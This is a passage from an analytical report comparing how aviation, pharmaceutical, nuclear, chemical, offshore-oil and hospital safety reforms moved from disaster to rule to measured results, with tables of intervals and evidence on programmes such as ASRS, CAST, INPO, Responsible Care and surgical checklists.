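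| Penalties | Fines; suspension or loss of certificates | Warning letters, import bans, seizures, court orders, fines and prosecution |

Both industries demand proof before use and collect reports afterwards, but with different emphasis. Aviation puts more weight on reports because crews constantly make and catch small errors that resemble the ones that lead to crashes. Drug regulators put more weight on proof because a harmful medicine may give no visible warning. In the example above, nurses' reports, however candid, could not have revealed the doubled heart-attack rate without a comparison group.

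The two industries also get their reports from different sources. An aviation report usually comes from the person who made the mistake, who needs protection from punishment. A drug report usually concerns harm to a third party, and the company that has to pass it on stands to lose sales. An amnesty would do little good there, so the law relies on deadlines and penalties. In aviation, a 15-day deadline would not make a pilot confess to an error that nobody else had seen.

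The pharmaceutical industry's largest gap is in independent investigation. When a drug turns out to be dangerous, the agency that approved it also judges the new evidence, and may have to admit its own mistake. The FDA has a separate office that monitors drugs after approval, and it calls on outside advisers, as it did before allowing natalizumab back on the market. Neither the office nor the advisers have authority like the NTSB's to investigate the FDA and publish the findings.

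## How long did aviation and pharmaceuticals take?

Both industries built their safety arrangements piece by piece, usually after people had died. Each reform can be timed from the disaster to a rule, from the rule to a system that people used, and from that system to a measured gain in safety. Governments have often produced the rule within a year or two. The later steps have usually taken far longer, although one of aviation's most useful reforms was running within 17 months.

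### A warning that stopped at one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the flight for its approach, and the crew took this as permission to descend at once, although high ground still lay ahead. According to NASA, investigators blamed a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly and air traffic terminology that confused the crew.

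Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, the crew realized this after landing and told United, which sent out a cautionary notice. So United had a reporting culture of sorts, but the industry had no way to get the warning to TWA.

The FAA and NASA signed an agreement to create ASRS, the confidential reporting system, on 15 August 1975, and NASA opened it on 15 April 1976. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) gives the first results. In three months NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, although the contractor's seven staff did not start processing reports until the end of that period. By mid-August the FAA and others had answered 108 of the alerts. In 70 cases they had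 acted, were acting or planned to act, but in 19 of those the work had begun before the alert arrived. About 99% of the people who reported gave enough detail for NASA to contact them, so they evidently trusted NASA with their names.

ASRS was set up quickly, partly because it was small and voluntary. It needed no Act of Congress, an existing agency could host it, and airlines did not have to buy anything. Nobody can count the crashes it prevented, although NASA can count the hazards that somebody fixed after an alert.

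### Eighty per cent in ten years

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. Membership was voluntary, but each member sent officials senior enough to commit their organisation to specific actions.

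Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, describes its work in detail in AeroSafety World (2007), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. CAST began with the types of accident that killed the most people. Its first study group took ten well-documented cases of "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The group wrote out the chain of events in each crash, looked for points where something could have broken it, and came up with 106 possible remedies. A separate group then assessed whether each remedy was affordable, technically feasible and quick enough. The first analysis took until November 1998, 21 months after the commission had set the goal. By October 2007 CAST had 65 safety projects and had completed 40 of them.

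The FAA's original target was the number of fatal accidents per million flight hours, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2000). CAST later adopted "fatality risk", which ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* explains. For each accident, analysts take the share of people on board who died, so a crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and a crash that kills a tenth counts as 0.1. They add up these shares and divide by the number of flights. US airlines had 62 fatal accidents between 1987 and 2000, excluding deliberate attacks. Their shares added up to 43.9 over about 118 million departures, so a person boarding a random flight had about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of dying.

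The new measure gives the most weight to the worst crashes, so three fatal turbulence accidents together counted as only 0.03 of a planeload. But CAST therefore reported on a slightly different goal from the one it had been given.

By the end of September 2007, CAST estimated the reduction at 73%. Analysts reviewed past accidents and judged how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of each one, allowing for how widely the industry had adopted the project. As a simplified example, suppose a crash killed everyone on board, a new alarm would have had a 90% chance of preventing it, and half the fleet now has the alarm. The project is then credited with preventing 45% of the deaths in that crash. CAST's total depended heavily on its members' judgement of their own projects. The figure later rose to 83%. SpaceNews traces that number to an airline trade group's award nomination for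 2008, and the FAA has since repeated it.

Actual deaths give a rough check on the claim by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft, with deaths equal to 13.9 full planeloads. That is 0.6 planeloads a year, down about 81% from 3.1 a year in 1987–2000. The number of accidents fell by only about half, from 5.5 to 2.8 a year. These figures are not adjusted for traffic, and both periods include the year 2000, but they suggest that CAST's claim was about right for deaths and would have overstated the fall in accidents.

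Airline deaths need to be compared over a long period because one crash can greatly change a year's figures. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists 380 deaths on US airlines in 1996, 8 in 1997 and 1 in 1998, when CAST had barely finished its first study.

CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025, a collision near Reagan National Airport killed 67 people. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists failure to act on warning signals in time among the causes. The industry had much better channels for warnings than in 1974, when the warning had not reached the people who needed it, but still nobody acted in time.

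### Two decades of safety management systems

The SMS spread far more slowly than ASRS. ICAO first required one in 2001, for air traffic services, according to the aviation news service AIN (2012). In March 2006 ICAO adopted a standard that governments should require every airline to have an SMS, and it expected compliance by 2009. The FAA told ICAO that both the agency and the American industry would miss that date.

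In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in August 2010 with an Act that ordered the FAA to issue a rule on airline safety management systems (SMS) by 30 July 2012. The FAA published a proposal in November 2010 but did not issue the final rule until January 2015. GAO's *Aviation Safety* reports that FAA officials blamed part of the delay on the difficulty of the cost-benefit analysis. Meanwhile, some companies appeared to be waiting for the rule before doing anything.

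FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) shows why the rule was hard to justify. The FAA identified 123 airline accidents in ten years that a safety management system might have made less likely or less severe. It estimated the rule's benefits over the following decade at $105 million to $242 million in present value, against costs of $135 million, excluding what airlines would spend to fix the hazards they found. At the low end of that estimate, the
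 benefits would not have covered the costs. It is harder for an agency to justify a rule by the accidents it would prevent when accidents are already rare.

Airlines had until March 2018 to comply. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), all 70 did, twelve years after ICAO's standard.

Aircraft manufacturers took longer still. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In December 2020 Congress ordered a rule requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems (SMS). The FAA issued it in April 2024 and extended it to charter and air-tour operators. The text in eCFR gave existing manufacturers six months from 28 May 2024 to submit a plan. If they meet the final deadline in May 2027, more than eight and a half years will have passed since the first crash. Many makers of aircraft parts are still not covered, although FAA's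 *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024) invites them to join a voluntary programme.

The FAA has also been slow to set up its own SMS. It began introducing SMS internally in 2005 but did not announce a new office to run a single system for the whole agency until January 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Meeting the deadline will not show whether the systems work. AeroSafety World's *Not Just a Date on the Calendar*, a September 2026 opinion piece by the pilot and auditor Raul Bonadia Rodrigues, notes that about 1,848 charter operators must comply, most with only one or two aircraft. These small operators rarely have a safety department, so they are tempted to produce the documents and move on. Rodrigues thinks the better test is whether staff still use and trust the system in 2028 and 2029. There is reason to expect culture to lag behind compliance because, according to the National Academies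 committee, an organisation's visible features are the easiest part of its culture to change and its underlying assumptions are the hardest.

### Drug laws that were waiting for a disaster

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required a safety test, and the company had tested only the flavour. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

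President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about nine months after the deaths. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress since 1933, and the deaths broke a deadlock of almost five years.

The biggest test of the 1938 Act was thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company launched in 1957. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Under the Act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept sending the application back. In November 1961 the German maker withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.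 Even there, protection had a large gap, because the American company had already given tablets to more than a thousand doctors as an "investigational" drug, with little supervision.

Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962, 11 months after the withdrawal. Again, Congress already had legislation to work from, because Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mostly about prices. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve it before sale instead of simply not objecting.

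Putting the new standard into practice took much longer. The FDA did not define in detail an adequate and well-controlled trial until 1970. It also had to review the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when nobody had to prove that they worked. By 1984 it had dealt with most of about 3,400 products and judged roughly 1,050 of them ineffective, including some that patients had been taking for decades.

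### From factory rules to factory habits

The 1962 amendments also gave legal force to GMP, the manufacturing rules for medicines. The FDA issued its first GMP rules in June 1963, yet in 1970 and 1971 contaminated bottles of intravenous fluid from one large American manufacturer infected hundreds of hospital patients. In September 1978 the FDA replaced the rules with a much fuller version that is still the core of the American requirements. Another 30 years passed before regulators and companies agreed on ICH Q10, a broader quality guideline.

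Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, shows that a factory's records could still differ greatly from what happened inside it. An internal investigation in 2004 found that staff had invented test data to win approvals in many countries. Dinesh Thakur, the manager who had led the investigation, resigned and took the evidence to the FDA in 2005. The agency blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs in 2008. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. GMP depends on records, so a company that fabricates them defeats much of the system. It took an insider to expose the fraud, and even then the case lasted eight years. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes warning letters from as recently as 2026 over contamination and unreliable data at factories in the United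 States and Mexico.

The FDA now wants to know how far above the legal minimum each factory operates. It first proposed a rating for this in 2019, after a task force on drug shortages recommended one, according to *QMM* (Eglovitch, 2026). Under the resulting Quality Management Maturity programme, three assessors spend up to five days with a factory and score it from 1 to 5 in five areas. On one question about decisions, a factory scores 1 if it does not consider risk, 2 if it considers risk inconsistently, and 3 if it considers risk systematically in commercial production.

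*An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) reports scores for the nine sites that volunteered for the first round in 2024. The weakest site scored between 2.2 and 2.7 across the five areas, and the strongest scored between 4.4 and 4.9. All nine had satisfactory inspection records, so sites that complied with GMP still varied widely in maturity. The average was highest for employee engagement, at 4.1, and only 3.3 for managing risks to quality, which is more central to safety. The sites were also volunteers, and factories that expect to score badly have little reason to apply.

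Seven years after the first proposal, the FDA's assessment is still a voluntary prototype. Assessors had scored some questions inconsistently, so the FDA simplified them. A second round ran from September 2025 to April 2026, and FDA (2026) invited up to nine more sites to join a third. Part of the FDA's difficulty is commercial, because buyers do not pay more for drugs from well-run factories. Quality problems and manufacturing delays caused 42% of new shortages between 2022 and 2024. Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reports that some drug companies doubt the scheme and think new data analysis offers better ways to predict quality.

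### The intervals compared

In the table, "rule" includes a formal agreement or a national goal, because neither ASRS nor CAST began with a regulation.

| Reform | Disaster to rule | Rule to working system | System to measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting (ASRS) | 8 months (December 1974 to August 1975) | 8 months (opened April 1976) | First fixes within 4 months; effect on accidents unknown |
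| Joint accident reduction (CAST) | 2½ years from the first crash in the series, 1 month from the last (goal set February 1997) | 21 months (first analysis November 1998) | About 9 years (73% estimated reduction, 2007) |
| SMS for airlines | 18 months to the Act, 6 years to the FAA rule (from the February 2009 crash) | 3 years (March 2018) | No separate measurement |
| SMS for aircraft manufacturers | 26 months to the Act, 5½ years to the FAA rule (from October 2018) | 3 years (due May 2027) | None yet |
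| Proof that a drug is safe | About 9 months (1937 to June 1938) | Months | 22 years to its great test (thalidomide, 1960) |
| Proof that a drug works | 11 months (November 1961 to October 1962) | 7½ years (trial standards, 1970) | 14 years (most older drugs reviewed by 1984) |
| GMP | 19 months (November 1961 to June 1963) | 15 years (fuller rules, 1978) | Maturity still uneven 46 years later |

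The pattern of quick rules and slow results holds, with some qualifications. Legislators act quickly after a disaster, but regulators can take years to write the detailed rules. The 1938 and 1962 laws were also less sudden than they look, because Congress already had bills or hearings under way. A disaster seems to speed up a reform most when someone has already drafted it. The table also includes only reforms that happened, so the first interval would be longer if it counted disasters that led to no rule, or to one that Congress soon forgot.

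The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the main exception to slow implementation. It asked people to send information to someone they could trust, so it could be useful before every airline had changed its habits. A safety management system requires each company to change how its managers make decisions, and good manufacturing practice requires the same change in every factory. Those reforms took much longer to carry out, and their benefits are harder to isolate.

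### How much was technology?

Better technology explains a large part of aviation's improvement. The clearest example is the terrain warning system, which warns pilots that they are about to hit the ground and whose later versions have a safety record that few changes in management can match. Flight Safety Foundation notes that the TWA crash prompted calls for such devices and for confidential reporting. The later versions compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. AeroSafety World (2009) reported early that year that no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever had a controlled-flight-into-terrain accident.

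Safety was also improving long before anybody required an SMS. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has tracked the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide. *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024) puts it at 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and MIT News gives 1 in 1.3 million for 1988–1997 and 1 in 2.7 million for 1998–2007. The risk had dropped by about 87% before most airlines had to have an SMS. It then fell to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. If the risk halves every decade, CAST could have expected a cut of about 50% without doing anything unusual, although the American trend may not match the world's.

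However, one device cannot account for most of CAST's result. Controlled flight into terrain made up about 19% of US fatality risk in 1987–2000, so eliminating it would have left about four fifths of the risk in place. Loss of control in flight made up 60%. CAST addressed that through aircraft design, written procedures and pilot training, and has not published how much each contributed. Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008), in *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps*, examined 558 US airline mishaps and found that the share involving pilot error fell from 42% in 1983–1987 to 25% in 1998–2002, while the overall mishap rate stayed fairly stable. Better training could explain the fall in pilot error, but so could cockpits that make errors harder to commit.

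Private flying offers a rough comparison. A joint committee of government and industry took on the same task there as CAST did for airlines, yet *Flying* reports no significant improvement in the fatal accident rate for more than a decade. Private pilots often fly older aircraft, but they also have no employer to require training or act on a report. The comparison suggests that a good committee is not enough, but it doesn't show whether equipment or management made the difference.

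Equipment and culture are hard to separate, because a warning helps only if the crew believes it. The FAA and airlines learned from voluntary reports that terrain alarms sometimes sounded when there was no danger and that pilots were getting used to them. CAST adopted two measures to reduce the false alarms, and reports of them fell. In 2012 the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off a working terrain alarm, apparently thinking it was faulty, and flew into a mountain, killing all 45 people on board.

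In medicine, technology explains less of the safety gain from the early laws. In 1937, Massengill could have fed diethylene glycol to a few animals and found that it was poisonous. Laboratories can now detect it cheaply, but somebody has to require the test and carry it out. In 2022, syrups contaminated with diethylene glycol or a closely related chemical killed about 70 children in The Gambia and about 200 in Indonesia.

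## Did other industries mature faster?

The nuclear power, chemical and hospital industries began large safety reforms in the last decades of the twentieth century, and the people leading them hoped to move faster than aviation had. Nuclear utilities and chemical companies each tried to police themselves after an accident at one company turned the public against their whole industry. Hospitals borrowed methods from airlines and set themselves a five-year target. Nuclear utilities did best, but still needed about ten years. Hospitals made some gains much faster, but only in narrow tasks whose results they could count.

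### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, but the company sent no new instructions to its other customers.

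On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The operators again cut back the emergency water, and more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak. Part of the core melted. Too little radiation escaped to harm local residents, but the accident destroyed a reactor that had only begun operating the year before. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, report that the valve had failed eleven times before and that nobody had shared this across the industry. Similarly, Flight 514 had crashed in 1974 after United's warning did not reach other airlines.

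Before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, many utility executives treated a nuclear plant like a coal plant, watching its output and leaving the rest to the staff. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to meeting those of the nuclear regulator, the NRC. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a retired admiral from the nuclear navy as its first chief executive. Some people now propose INPO as a model for AI companies.

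The standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and credits INPO with much of the change that followed. The title refers to the utilities' shared fate. After Three Mile Island, each owner knew that another accident anywhere in the country might close its own reactors, so a well-run company had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one.

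### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, 26 utilities owned the 104 US reactors, on 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the site, where it watched crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to confuse ticking boxes with running well. Inspectors on loan took home ideas from the plants they had visited.

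INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, another 40 to 50% got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all conference guests, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

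A bad grade brought higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment, because the mutual company that insured the utilities' plants charged well-rated sites less. The insurer also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equally good oversight elsewhere. No utility had ever tried to leave INPO. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the ways it held plants to account, along with numerical grades, confidentiality and "tough language".

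INPO also matched industry salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

INPO had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. This mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, including operators asleep on the job. The utility did not fix them. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, and in 1988 INPO helped to force out the company's leaders. Private pressure had failed for more than two years, and INPO won its reputation for toughness only after the government stepped in.

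INPO keeps its grades secret, on the theory that people speak more frankly to an inspector who will not publish. An industry-commissioned review in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities accepted only the rest of the review. Campaigners then fought in court for INPO's reports and finally lost in 1993. Secrecy probably helps inspectors, but the public has to judge INPO mostly by what happens at the plants.

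### How much did INPO achieve?

American nuclear plants certainly ran better. By INPO's count, a typical reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s. By about 2010 the average was one unplanned shutdown every three years, and most of the drop came by the early 1990s. Each shutdown means something went wrong and puts stress on the safety equipment. Output improved more slowly. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review* (2012) shows reactors producing 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

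It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC wrote many new rules after the accident, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits those rules, tougher enforcement and protest movements that had learned enough engineering to challenge the plants. Owners also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. In the mid-1980s INPO found American plants performing worse than those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland, so some of the improvement came from adopting methods that already worked elsewhere.

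Fewer shutdowns do not prove that a meltdown became less likely, either. American reactors ran for roughly 3,000 reactor-years between 1980 and 2010 without a meltdown. That record rules out only a rate above about 1 in 1,000 per reactor per year, by the same arithmetic as for rare drug reactions. With 104 reactors, it is still compatible with a meltdown every ten years or so.

One plant, Davis-Besse again, came uncomfortably close. In early 2002 workers found that leaking coolant had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, which was meant to be six inches thick. In places, only the stainless-steel lining, three-eighths of an inch thick, was left to hold back the coolant. Blandford and May call this a management failure by the owner, the NRC and INPO. They think the owner ignored several signs of corrosion because it put production first. The federal government later charged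 two former employees and a contractor with hiding evidence from the regulator.

INPO had been inspecting plants for about twenty years by then, and the NRC had put Davis-Besse in its best category shortly before the discovery. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant keep running partly to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. As in 1977, there had been a warning elsewhere, because reactors abroad had already had trouble with similar parts. American officials and companies either did not know about that trouble or wrongly decided that it did not apply to them.

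INPO has since changed how it works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026) records a conference session in which INPO's head, Robert Willard, said it now monitors plants continuously instead of "every couple of years" and shares far more with the regulator than it did 13 years earlier. A senior NRC official recalled that INPO had sometimes spotted a decline at a plant that still met every rule. The NRC is now considering lighter oversight because the plants perform so well. That change would provide some evidence of how much INPO depends on the NRC's backing.

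### The chemical industry without an inspector

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a voluntary safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American trade association adopted it in October 1989. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that trade associations adopt them only where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself. American chemical companies fitted that description, as the share of the public with a favourable view of them fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls also found that people did not distinguish one company from another.

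So the chemical companies had a shared fate too, at least in reputation. Their rules were thorough, with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. The association had never expelled a company for falling short. One board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

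King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the federal government's register of toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Because some chemicals are more harmful per pound than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to those that companies must legally report in smaller spills. Among the 246 chemicals they weighted, one with a one-pound reporting limit counts 5,000 times as much per pound as one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

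Companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies. After joining, they improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which in effect compares each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. But few companies joined or left during the period, so this method had few changes in membership to compare. The study suggests that membership did not speed up improvement, and is weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down.

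Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over these years, so a member company could have credited Responsible Care for its own falling emissions. Only a comparison with non-members would have revealed the problem. King and Lenox raise the possibility that the programme helped indirectly, by drawing attention to the companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found a worse result with more years of data. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for companies choosing whether to join. On average, members' plants emitted about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

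However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimates that membership in Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. Companies may have followed the codes where they stood to benefit. An explosion wrecks the owner's plant and kills its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Both studies depend on statistical adjustments for which firms joined, so neither estimate is exact.

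Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, gives two reasons companies had to join a self-regulation scheme without changing much. Dirty companies gain the most from looking respectable, so a scheme that cannot refuse members will attract them. Once inside, each company can leave the expensive work to the others, since the whole industry benefits from a better reputation. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect a reputation, unlike a fishery or a forest, by changing what the public believes.

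The association's first serious outside checks came twelve years after the launch. In 2002 one of its representatives told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Over the next few years, outside certification of the whole management system became a condition of membership. A federal report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to bring about the reforms, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. The data in both pollution studies end by 2001, so they cannot show whether certification worked.

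### When the safety body is also the lobbyist

American offshore oil companies relied on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also their main lobbyist in Washington. The government copied many of those standards into its own rules. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning whatever nearly every operator could already meet. The institute also spent years opposing a rule to make every company run a safety management system, an approach Britain had required since soon after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

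In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The government announced the mandatory system that September. A survey of the crew weeks before the explosion had found the rig "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management, although 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger.

In the commission's most useful comparison, the death rate of offshore workers per hour worked from 2004 to 2009 was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so differences between companies cannot fully explain the gap. The weather, the age of the platforms and the mix of jobs may account for some of it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that regulation mattered.

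### Hospitals and the five-year goal

In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. It recommended much of what airlines had done, including confidential reporting and a culture that looked for faults in the system before blaming a person. It called for errors to be cut by at least 50% within five years.

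Nobody could tell whether hospitals met the goal, because the country had no agreed way of counting errors. The best early evidence came from North Carolina, where hospitals had been unusually active in improving patient safety. *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan, Parry and colleagues, 2010) examined 2,341 randomly chosen admissions to ten hospitals there between 2002 and 2007. Reviewers read the records and found 588 cases in which treatment had harmed a patient, about 25 per 100 admissions, and judged 63% of them preventable. The rate of harm did not change significantly over the six years.

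*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, nearly two decades after the report. It found at least one harmful event in 23.6% of admissions and a preventable one in 6.8%. The figures are weak evidence that nothing has improved since the North Carolina study, because the two studies covered different states and used different definitions, and reviewers often disagree about what was preventable. Still, harm in almost a quarter of admissions is very high for an industry that set out to copy aviation.

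Hospitals have made some progress since. Eldridge, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients, 2010–2019*, tracked 21 kinds of harm, using the same definitions each year. Among heart attack patients, the rate fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays. It fell by similar proportions for patients with heart failure or pneumonia and for those having major surgery, but did not change for patients with other conditions.

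### Two fast successes and one failure

One group of hospitals improved within months. Intensive-care patients often have a tube in a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can kill them. In 2004, hospitals in Michigan began the Keystone project, which required doctors to follow five steps when inserting a tube, including washing their hands, covering the patient fully and cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine. A nurse could stop a doctor who missed a step. Each unit counted its infections and regularly saw its infection rate.

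*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports results from 103 intensive care units. Before the intervention, the median unit had 2.7 infections for every 1,000 days that patients had a catheter in place. Within three months the median was zero. The average, which a few units with high rates pulled upwards, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 within 18 months.

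The Michigan project had no comparison group. When England ran a similar programme in more than 200 units, infections fell by about 60%, but they were already falling in units that had not yet started it. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013), the study of the English programme, attributes much of the improvement to a wider trend. The steps themselves have good scientific support, but it is unclear how much the programme added to what hospitals were already doing.

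The surgical checklist comes even more directly from aviation. It has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11% to 7%.

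Ontario then told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. The study was large enough to rule out anything like the earlier result, in which deaths in the eight hospitals fell by nearly half. At best, the checklist had cut the odds of death in Ontario by about 20%.

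The most likely explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without having the conversation. Hospitals had to report using the checklist, and a form is easy to complete. Three months may have been too short for surgeons to change how they worked, and Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. The first trial may also have exaggerated the benefit, since it had no comparison group and its hospitals had chosen to take part.

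A randomised trial in Norway helps to distinguish between these explanations. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) had surgical departments in two hospitals adopt the checklist one after another, in random order, with staff training. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So the checklist can work when staff learn to use it, but a government cannot get the same effect by requiring hospitals to report that they use it. Ontario's hospitals reported full compliance within months, with no measurable improvement in patient outcomes.

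### Which conditions went with speed?

| Reform | Who had to change | Who checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every nuclear utility | Inspectors from INPO and other plants, with an insurer and a regulator behind them | Most of the fall in shutdowns came within about ten years |
| Responsible Care before certification | 130 to 160 chemical companies | The companies themselves | No faster fall in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
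| American hospitals, all errors | Thousands of hospitals | Several bodies, with no common count of harm | No clear fall in North Carolina by 2007; some falls in specific harms after 2010 |
| Keystone | 103 intensive-care units | Each unit, by counting infections | Median infection rate of zero within three months |
| Ontario's checklist | 101 hospitals | Hospitals, by reporting their own compliance | No detectable fall in deaths after three months |

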